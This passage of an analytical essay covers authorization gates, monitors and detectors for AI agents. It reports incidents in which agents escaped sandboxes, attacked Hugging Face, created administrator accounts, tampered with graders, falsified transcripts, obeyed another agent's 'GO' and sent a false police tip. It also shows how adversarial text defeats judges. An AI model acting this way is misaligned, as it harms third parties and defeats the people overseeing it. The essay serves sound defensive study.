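The results don't show how often unsanctioned actions would occur in other settings. They occurred in 8% of all runs and in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope, although agents also went out of scope in runs without this mistake. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

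In *Incident Report*, a weblog post on the case, Willison (2026) found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the case also shows how easily a harm gap can go unnoticed. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, yet it left out the rule. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. When a more capable model replaces an older one, the rules may no longer cover everything the agent can do.

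### Steps that comply and together cause harm

Rules can also miss harm from a combination of individually acceptable actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to collect quotes for a new bathroom. The assistant replies to one builder by email, accepts a quote of $3,000, and then pays in instalments.

| Step | What the gate checks | Decision | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, email accepting the quote | The email contains no personal data | Allow | $0 |
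| Monday, $500 to the builder | The day's total is $500 | Allow | $500 |
| Tuesday to Saturday, $500 a day to the builder | Each day's total is $500 | Allow | $3,000 |

The user hasn't revoked access, so every step complies with all three of the assistant's rules. Yet the email committed the user to $3,000 of work they never ordered, and the payments completed the purchase.

In principle, a gate that records past actions can handle combinations like this. A rule that the assistant may not commit the user to more than $1,000 in total would forbid the email. That rule would close the harm gap, but the gate would need a detector to recognise that the email accepts an offer, and the detector would sometimes miss a commitment.

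People also have to think of each harmful combination in advance, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Twelve kinds of action form 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 ordered triples, counting repeats. Most are harmless, but reviewers can't tell which are harmful without considering the circumstances.

Banks face the same problem with lending decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, studied a simulated lender with 200 automated components that approve or refuse credit. Each component lowers an applicant's score when it is uncertain about them:

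score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty.

Here λ measures how cautious the component is. The component approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. A local check tests whether applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision, and every component always passes.

Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy on average, but one group has short credit histories, so the uncertainty is 0.65 for its members and 0.30 for the others. If λ is 1 and one applicant from each group has an estimated creditworthiness of 0.9, the applicant with the long history scores 0.60 and the one with the short history scores 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would admit only the applicant with the long history.

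In the simulation, a shared signal about losses made all the components more cautious over time. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05, the limit for the whole lender, to 0.41, while the local check found no violations. When de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues added a monitor that measured the overall gap and reduced some components' authority whenever the gap exceeded the limit, it stayed at about 0.052.

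The study's evidence about interaction between agents is weaker than its set-up suggests. Much of the problem is that the local rule omits approval rates, since even a single component with this formula would favour applicants with long histories. The shared signal adds to the problem by pushing all the components in the same direction. The monitor is also idealised, since it reads the exact gap without delay, whereas a real bank might have unreliable information about who belongs to which group. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and acknowledge that monitoring overall patterns can miss harms that leave those patterns unchanged, so a bank still has to decide which patterns to measure.

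### Refusing whatever the rules don't permit

One way to address both kinds of gap is to deny access by default, so that a new or forgotten tool stays unusable until someone approves it. Since the incident, AISI has partly adopted this approach. It now requires a reason for granting internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. Bhushan similarly recommends that each agent or tool in a chain receive no more authority than the one that called it.

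Refusal by default doesn't help when an action never reaches the gate, or when the agent uses a permitted action for an unforeseen purpose. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and many such tools are on GitHub, the code-sharing site where the most serious attempt took place. A list of permitted websites that included GitHub would not have prevented that attempt unless the rule also distinguished downloading from posting. The bathroom purchase would also pass, because it consists entirely of emails and small payments, which the user has permitted.

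### Listing effects instead of actions

A rule about bank transfers doesn't cover payments from saved cards, but a rule about money leaving the user's control covers both. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design based on the second kind of rule. An agent that operates a computer can often achieve the same result by clicking a button, typing a command or running a script. A translator for each route converts the request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for which recipient and in what quantity. The gate applies its rules to this description, so requests with the same effect get the same verdict under the same conditions.

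The gate then issues a ticket that works only for that route, because another route might have different default settings. Just before the effect occurs, the gate checks the request again in case the recipient, the permission or the state of the system has changed.

This would close the gap at the shopping site if someone had registered the site as a route and its translator reported the amount correctly. Zhu and Wang also cover one harmful combination of actions. Their system labels confidential data when an agent reads it and treats a later message that sends the data to an outsider as a disclosure, even if the rules allow both the reading and the sending. People still have to define every other combination and list the relevant effects. If nobody has listed "accepts a contract" as an effect, the system treats the email to the builder as an ordinary message.

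### Enforcement in the operating system

Checks in the kernel catch routes that developers forget, and an agent can't remove them by changing its own code. This is the strongest of the replies for path gaps on a single machine. Khan's network block and Son's gateway both show that it can work, but Son's count also shows that a kernel can have ungated paths.

A network block can restrict a tool to certain addresses, but it lets through attempts to deceive someone at those addresses as well as routine enquiries. AISI's virtual machines, also a low-level barrier, held while the agents misused a connection they were allowed to use.

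Some effects also happen on machines that the operator doesn't control. If the assistant emails a relative asking them to pay the builder, the relative makes the payment from their own computer. The assistant's gate can check the email but not the payment.

### Evidence tied to an inventory

An operator can support a claim of complete mediation with an inventory of every route by which the agent can have an effect. Zhu and Wang built one for a reference system with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces (graphical controls, typed commands, direct connections between programs, scripts and MCP), which gives 60 routes. A checker confirms that every path from a registered starting point to its effect passes through a point where the gate can stop it. The approval applies only to that version of the inventory, and a ticket issued under one version doesn't work under another.

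Reviewers can test the claim that every action passes through the gate because it is stated as a list of 60 routes. Finding a 61st route would disprove it. When Zhu and Wang deliberately introduced 24 errors into the coverage evidence, the checker rejected all of them.

The checker examines only what is in the inventory. The proofs assume that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly, and Zhu and Wang don't claim to find routes missing from the inventory. Their tests also used a reference system rather than a product in daily use.

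An inventory is especially hard to keep accurate with agents, because an agent that can install software or write scripts may create a new route after the inspection. An operator can forbid this, which makes the agent less useful, or repeat the inspection after every change, which takes time. Even a perfect inventory would leave harm gaps open. For example, the assistant could still buy the bathroom even if the inventory included both the email to the builder and the six payments, with a gate on each route.

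## Compromise of the evaluator

Even with a gate on every route, the payment cap holds only if the evaluator assesses each transfer correctly. A $5,000 transfer could get through if the agent can overwrite the gate's running totals, someone has raised the cap to $50,000, the gate takes the amount from the agent's description, or the gate's code contains a bug. In each case the gate checks the transfer and approves it. A person who approves actions can fail in similar ways.

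### Where the evaluator runs

An operating system normally prevents one running program, or process, from changing another's memory, but no such barrier exists within a process. If the gate and the agent's software run in the same process, code that runs there can usually change both.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), an open-source set of tools for controlling agents, runs its policy engine in the same process as the agent. Developers add the engine to the agent's program, where it checks each tool call against written rules. Microsoft describes this as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) compares AGT with the paper's own design and points out that code in the shared process could alter the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly.

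How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If the model can only name a tool, a recipient and an amount, it can't access the engine's memory unless the surrounding software has a flaw. If it can run its own code in the engine's process, it could set the cap to any amount.

AgentKernel puts the evaluator in a separate security kernel and treats the agent, including its model, as untrusted. The agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three connections that the security kernel controls. Before a tool starts, the security kernel determines which operations the tool may perform and has the operating system block all others, including any attempted by programs that the tool launches. Zou and colleagues argue that bypassing the rules would then be equivalent to escaping the operating system's kernel.

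This is a better position for an evaluator, but the comparison is between a released product and a design. Zou and colleagues rated both systems themselves, using public documentation and code, and they have not yet formally proved AgentKernel's guarantees or tested them under realistic attack. They allow developers to embed AgentKernel in the agent's application, and say the guarantee still holds because the agent has no credentials of its own. But if the agent's code runs in the same process, the embedded version has the weakness they identify in AGT.

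A separate evaluator also achieves little if the agent can act without its approval. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, therefore give the agent no credentials for making changes. They built their system for cloud computing, but the same steps would work for a $250 transfer to the landlord:

1. An approval service checks the proposal and signs a certificate that names the recipient, the amount and the period in which it is valid.
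2. The agent sends the certificate and its request to a broker, a separate service.
3. The broker checks the signature and confirms that the request matches the certificate. It also checks that the certificate is still valid and unused, and that neither the rules nor the relevant circumstances have changed.
4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to this transfer and makes the payment itself.

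In He and Yu's design, the agent can't pay anyone directly as long as the bank accepts requests only from the broker. The design also requires trusting the broker's machine, two signing keys, the service that revokes certificates, the service that issues credentials, and the log of used certificates.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar gate as non-bypassable. Tools refuse any request without a signed permit for that exact action, and in Fatmi's tests on one workstation, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. But Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit. Coverage would have to be exactly 1 for bypass to be impossible, and read literally, 0.9993 means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests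 introduced by the test, so the measure may have counted some attempts that never executed.

| Where the evaluator runs | Example | What an agent would have to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | AGT's policy engine | The shared process |
| In a separate kernel | AgentKernel | The operating system's kernel, or a route outside the three connections |
| In a separate service that holds the credentials | He and Yu's broker | The broker, a signing key, or the target system's access controls |

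Designers also disagree about whether a language model or classifier belongs in the trusted computing base. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, leave them out because they may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Zou and colleagues include two model-based checks and acknowledge that the resulting trusted base is large and hard to assure.

Zou and colleagues' accounting is more accurate. Sharma and Shah concede that some policies depend on a classifier, and say that the guarantee then covers how the system enforces the classifier's verdict, not whether the verdict is correct. If the classifier wrongly clears an email that contains personal data, a flawless gate will send it. The user therefore has to trust the classifier, even if the architecture diagram puts it outside the trusted base.

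### A small change to the rules

An evaluator can run in a secure environment and still enforce the wrong rules. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change can reverse the behavior of a rule-following system. They programmed a robot to help a player win a prize in a guessing game. The robot predicted the outcome of each possible action, scored the outcomes, and chose the action with the best score. When the score depended on the player's success, the robot helped the player.

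Vanderelst and Winfield then made a small change to the robot's scoring without changing its ability to predict outcomes. One version competed with the player, and another worked to make the player lose. They concluded that preventing such misuse takes laws and oversight as well as engineering. The researchers made the change themselves, with full access to the code, so the experiment is evidence of what such a change does but not of how easily an agent could make one.

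The rule for the payment cap is just as easy to reverse. Adding two zeros to the 500 in its test raises the daily limit to $50,000. The proof that no counter can exceed the cap still holds, but for the new number. The broker proposed by He and Yu wouldn't catch the change either. It checks only that the version of the rules on a certificate matches the version in force, so it rejects old certificates but accepts new ones once an attacker has replaced the rules.

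### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked the systems that were testing them. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran the agents in sandboxes with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI states that the agents got around the network restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

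On 19 July, agents went further into OpenAI's own infrastructure twice. In one episode, they took control of the machine beneath their sandbox and moved into connected systems. In the other, agents running a different internal model gained administrator access to a research cluster and credentials for other services. OpenAI also said, in an account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that five agents, building on what others had done, ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. The agents could therefore alter parts of the system that judged them.

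The account of the events of 19 July relies on OpenAI's report, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. For that period, METR had thousands of the agents' messages and more than a thousand transcripts recording each agent's actions and written reasoning.

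METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given unsolvable tasks by mistake, so they looked for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier target, while others tried to tamper with records or the grading itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the team's Redwood Research member, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task.

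They didn't trust this cheat because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents continued to attack Hugging Face for days after they had the correct answer, without any benefit to their scores. Instead of deterring them, the imaginary check gave them another evaluator to try to defeat.

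The scorer in these incidents decided whether an agent had completed a task, but the incidents are also relevant to gates, which decide whether an action may go ahead. An agent that needs a favourable verdict from either one to finish its task has the same reason to interfere with it. The incidents don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

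On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the activity. It has since begun to:

- run high-risk model code in virtual machines, with separate network controls that the code can't change;
- isolate, restrict or replace the shared services that agents had used as a way out;
- require monitoring of the models' written reasoning during training and tests in which its more capable models use tools;
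- test its defences continuously, using its own models as attackers.

These changes mostly reduce the agents' access to the systems that contain and evaluate them. OpenAI had monitors for written reasoning before July but wasn't running them on these tests. METR's outside investigation didn't cover the planned changes.

### Inputs that the agent controls

An agent may not need access to the evaluator if it can change what the evaluator reads. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. All the transcripts it examined came from agents that had used the message board, so the rate among other agents could be very different.

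OpenAI reports that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. It also found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. If this description is right, the evaluation was protected because the graders relied on logs separate from the transcripts the agents altered.

A payment gate needs the same separation. Suppose the assistant proposes a $900 transfer but describes it as $90. A gate that reads the description will add $90 to the total and allow the payment. The gate should instead read the amount from the instruction the bank will carry out. He and Yu's broker does the equivalent by comparing the request's details with the certificate and then carrying out the request itself.

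The evaluator also relies on outside information, which may be out of date even if nobody has tampered with it. He and Yu don't assume that reports on the state of the target system are current. If the payment gate relied on an hour-old bank record, that record might not include this morning's $300 payment, and the gate could approve another $500. The earlier proof avoids this problem only because the gate keeps its own totals.

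Text is harder to protect than numbers. AgentKernel labels information by its source so that the rules can treat a user's request differently from an incoming email, for example. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write material that blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted passages, making the system underestimate how much of the result came from an untrusted source. The system would then apply its rules correctly, but to an email with the wrong label.

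### Faults in software with a proof

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can isolate programs from each other, such as a gate and an agent. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines.

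seL4's original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the startup code, and some low-level code that manages memory and the processor all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate controls, and the proof of correct behaviour doesn't rule out leaks through timing. If these assumptions hold and the system's permissions are set correctly, seL4 can stop the agent from editing the gate's totals, but it doesn't ensure that the $500 cap is the one the user wanted.

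*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three other verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found by reading and testing the code. A distributed system is software that runs across several computers and has to keep them consistent. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the verification guarantee.

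| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools used for verification | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified, which is good evidence that the proofs were effective. The bugs were concentrated at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For the payment gate, that boundary includes the code that reads the amount from a request and passes it to the test. If this code reads "1,000" as 1, the proof that the gate enforces the cap can still be valid for the amount it received, while the bank sends a thousand dollars. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing tool that focuses on such boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

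AI makes attackers more likely to find the remaining faults. In the July incidents, OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws, several in the service that supplied their software packages and others at Hugging Face. On 19 July they also adapted a published attack on the Linux kernel to take control of the machine running their sandbox. AgentKernel relies on Linux to enforce its limits on tools. Its builders compare bypassing their rules to escaping an operating system's kernel, which is less reassuring now that agents have escaped one.

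The same progress should make proofs less work to produce. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original seL4 proof was much shorter than 17.4 million lines, although the two projects used different proof languages and line counts are only a rough guide. If AI can do comparable work on software, it could become practical for developers to verify a gate and repeat the proof after every change.

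The example comes from mathematics, so it doesn't establish how much work it would take to verify a gate. But it suggests that developers could avoid some of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found by extending the proof to much of the connecting code, which contained 11 of the 16. Making proofs easier wouldn't prevent the three specification errors, since a proof takes the specification as given.

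### The person who approves

A person who approves actions needs accurate information and enough time to consider it. The OpenAI incidents show how approval can fail when the information is incomplete.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and obtaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders shut it down and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

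OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. The decision on 27 June may also have been hard to get right, since signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. The people involved had evidence of a problem before the attack on Hugging Face, but it was scattered among teams, and each decision let the tests continue or restart.

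OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The procedure therefore fails closed, since staff pause the activity if they are uncertain. But damage could still occur before then. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, so the activity could continue for up to an hour even if everyone meets the targets. The agents on the message board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 600 an hour.

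Requiring approval before each action removes that delay but can overwhelm the reviewer. Fatmi argues that manual approval can't keep up with every action an agent proposes. At 30 seconds per request, one person could make 960 decisions in an eight-hour day, while Fatmi's gate can process that many in under eight seconds. If an assistant makes 200 payments a day, the same person would need 100 minutes to review them. Approval is practical for small numbers of important actions, but a reviewer who has to approve everything will be under pressure to stop reading the requests.

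METR's three investigators faced this problem even after the event. They spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". A manager who must approve a long plan may likewise depend on an AI's summary, and if the agent that wants approval also writes the summary, it controls what the manager is told. The approval screen should at least take the recipient and amount from the request that the gate will release.

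The gate also has to verify who gave the approval. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything. A gate can guard against this by accepting approvals only through a channel that agents can't use, but that channel needs protection too. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems in July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A gate that accepted approval from any administrator would have accepted it from those accounts.

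Genuine administrators can also make mistakes or act in bad faith, and He and Yu don't assume otherwise. They still allow emergency access, which lets an authorised person act without the broker when something goes wrong. This access requires a separate login and leaves a record, but their guarantee doesn't cover it. An agent that persuades an administrator to use it can get a prohibited change made without defeating the broker.

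## Reliance on detection

An evaluator can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. The risk is lower for the payment cap and the revocation rule, because a program can check exactly whether they are met from recorded facts.

A program can check whether an email contains a sixteen-digit number, but applying the rule on personal data takes judgement. Two careful people might disagree about whether "the man in flat 6 has started chemotherapy" identifies anyone. A rule against deceptive messages is even harder to apply, because the evaluator needs facts from outside the message to tell whether a statement such as "I paid the invoice on Monday" is true. Both rules need a detector, so any guarantee about them has to allow for violations it misses.

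### How misses add up

Call the detector's miss rate b. Suppose an agent attempts H actions that break the rule and the detector misses each one independently. It catches all of them with probability (1 − b)ᴴ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − b)ᴴ.

If a detector has a 1% chance of missing each violating action, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the detector could miss only about 1 violation in 10,000.

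Most agents don't break a rule at every step. If each action has a probability q of being a violation, and each violation has a probability b of going undetected, Ray gives the chance of at least one miss over H actions as 1 − (1 − qb)ᴴ. If 1 action in 100 breaks the rule and b is 1%, the chance of a miss over 100 actions falls to about 1%. But an agent that has taken instructions from an attacker may attempt violations far more often.

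The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If an agent sends the same email 100 times and the detector always gives it the same score, either every copy gets through or none does. The chance of any miss is then only 1%, but a miss lets all 100 copies through. The average number of misses is one whether or not the misses are independent.

### The frontier between misses and false alarms

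The better a detector's scores separate violations from compliant actions, the fewer false alarms an operator must accept to reduce misses. Suppose the scores of compliant and violating emails follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart. This would be a good detector, since given one email of each kind, it would score the violating one higher 98% of the time.

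| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of at least one miss in 100 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 99% |
| 1% | 25% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 1% |

To get the last column down to 1%, the operator has to accept a gate that blocks three-quarters of legitimate emails.

The first two columns show a frontier, the lowest false-alarm rate available at each miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that every body of information has such a frontier. The best rule blocks an action when the evidence is much more probable if the action is a violation than if it is compliant. A better judge may get closer to the frontier, but no judge or combination of judges can get past it with the same information. This holds for a single decision, when the gate's choices don't affect what the agent proposes.

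Moving the frontier takes more information, such as who asked for the action, and a judge that can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Within each pair, the action and the wording of the instruction were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted material that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

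### When violations are rare

False alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the detector is much better than the one in the table. Suppose a detector misses 1% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant emails, and an office's agents send 100,000 emails, of which 100 break the rule on personal data. The detector catches 99 violations. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 compliant emails, so only about 1 alarm in 11 is real. If just 10 of the emails break the rule, about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

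People who review such alarms come to expect each one to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the company's training process, in which automated monitors flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The system's overall miss rate includes these dismissals as well as the detector's own errors.

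A search for rare incidents shows the scale of the problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic deliberately made this stage broad, so the number doesn't mean that the filter was poor. But a person who spent 30 seconds on each flagged transcript would need about 40 working years to review them all.

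Claude reviewed them instead and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious. That is reassuring only if Claude rarely misses such incidents, and finding these four is weak evidence of that. A reviewer that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 1 time in 16.

### Setting a threshold from examples

Operators rarely know how their detector's scores are distributed, so they have to set the threshold from examples. Ray analyses conformal calibration, which needs no assumption about that distribution. The operator collects known violations, has the detector score them, and picks a threshold that catches enough of them. To keep the chance of missing a violation during a task of H steps to at most δ, the method aims for a miss rate of δ/H at each step.

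The resulting guarantee holds on average over tasks and possible sets of examples. It requires future violations to be exchangeable with the examples, meaning nobody could tell them apart statistically if they were shuffled together.

The number of examples limits what an operator can certify. With n examples, the next violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. Even a threshold that catches all n therefore leaves a chance of up to 1/(n + 1) that the next one scores lower and gets through. For a 5% limit on a single step, the operator needs at least 19 examples. For a 5% limit on a 100-step task, the limit per step is 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 examples with no misses. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, but it requires records of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

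Ray tried this with 23 judges, including open and commercial language models and specialised guard models. Each judge scored the same 132 short texts from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The judges scored an attack higher than an ordinary request between 66% and 86% of the time, well below the 98% in the earlier example.

At the strictest target, a miss rate of 5%, calibration set every judge's threshold to block everything. The small sample would have forced this result even on a perfect judge. The target needs at least 19 attacks for calibration, but Ray calibrated on half of the texts at a time, and each half contained only 17 or 18.

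The looser targets are more informative. With a target of 10%, the Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of attacks and wrongly blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a sample this small, the threshold must be low enough to catch every attack in it, so the hardest attack to recognise determines how many ordinary requests the judge blocks. With a target of 20%, the same model missed about 14%, but the true rate could have been as high as 26%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target. The judges received only the short texts and might have done better with the surrounding conversation and tool calls.

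### Why ordinary examples don't protect against an adversary

An attacker breaks the assumption behind calibration by choosing violations unlike the examples. Ray works out what happens if an attacker can alter, within some limit, the text that the judge reads, while the action itself and its effect stay the same. Let η be the most that such changes can raise the miss rate at any threshold. The limit on the chance of an unsafe task then rises from δ to

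δ + Hη.

For a 100-step task with a 5% limit, an η of just one percentage point gives 5% + 100%, which guarantees nothing.

To measure the effect, Ray added a phrase of 16 tokens (word fragments) to what the judges read. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were consistent with no change. Ray chose the phrase in advance and used the same one on every judge, so an attacker who could experiment on a particular judge would probably raise its miss rate more.

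In theory, an operator can allow for the attacker by aiming for a miss rate of δ/H − η at each step. In the 100-step example, this works only if η is below 0.05 percentage points, and the increases Ray measured were at least 400 times that. The operator would also need proof that η can't exceed the value assumed. Experiments can't provide that proof because they measure only the effects of attacks that someone has tried.

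Training can make this worse even without an outside attacker. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector fires, the model may learn to avoid the detector instead of the forbidden behaviour. Anthropic modified the detector it uses in training environments to avoid creating that incentive. A miss rate measured on one model also may not hold for its successor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

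### What happens after a block

Tests on stored examples don't show how an agent responds to being blocked. Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate. When a gate blocks their first attempt at a violation, one gives up and the other tries a different violation. The second agent is far more dangerous behind an imperfect gate, but no record of their ungated behaviour can tell them apart. Ray therefore asks for tests of the agent with the gate switched on.

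In one such test, a small open model faced 949 attack scenarios from AgentDojo with no gate and then with each of two gates.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Strict, with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| Lighter, with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls. A gate that blocked the same share at random would let through about 10 of the 45 attacks, if each needed a single call and the agent never retried. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the amount of blocking rather than the judge's ability to tell attacks from legitimate calls. The lighter gate's improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

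Ray also compared runs of the same 389 scenarios with and without each gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse.

If an operator can describe the possible responses in a finite model, a standard calculation finds the best policy for the gate. In a two-step example with a 5% limit on unsafe outcomes, the best gate that used earlier proposals and scores had an intervention cost of 0.55, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. This counts against Baysal's design, in which the judge sees each action without its history. However, a gate could use past scores without showing the judge the conversation.

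The chance that at least one of 100 violations gets through also depends on how the gate responds to an alarm. If it ends the task at the first alarm, a violation gets through only if the detector misses the first violation, which lowers the chance from 63% to 1%. But if the detector also wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions, an agent that takes 100 compliant actions has a 63% chance of being cut off before it finishes.

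### Detection that comes too late

Many monitors read the record of what an agent has already done, so even a correct verdict comes after the effect and can't prevent it. An operator may still want such a monitor, since it can use evidence that wasn't available when the agent acted, but it doesn't enforce a limit.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's models ran commands on outside servers, got around restrictions on data and on their own web tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an invented witness.

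According to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. In this case, the spam filter kept the impact small before Anthropic knew about the tip.

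The case also involved a harm gap. Claude had instructions not to submit "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by ABC News. A gate that applied those instructions literally might have let the tip through. Someone reading the record the next morning would probably have noticed the tip.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay to the order in which Anthropic reviewed old transcripts. Anthropic began in July with its cybersecurity tests and reached "lower-risk" tasks such as this one last. That order makes sense when reviewers are short of time, but it means that problems in tasks thought to be low-risk take the longest to find.

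Harm grows the longer a fault goes unnoticed, because the fault can recur. If 1% of an assistant's 200 daily payments were wrong, 144 wrong payments would go out in 72 days. Press reports cited by Novaknown describe a real case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government form, one in May and 19 in August.

Reviewing only a sample of records causes missed violations in addition to the delay. If a monitor reads a share s of the records and misses a proportion b of the violations in them, the overall miss rate is 1 − s(1 − b). A monitor that reads a tenth of the records and misses 1% of the violations in them therefore misses about 90% of violations overall. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. One break-in from January 2026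 came to light only in August. According to Anthropic, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained the incident.

### Making a miss do less harm

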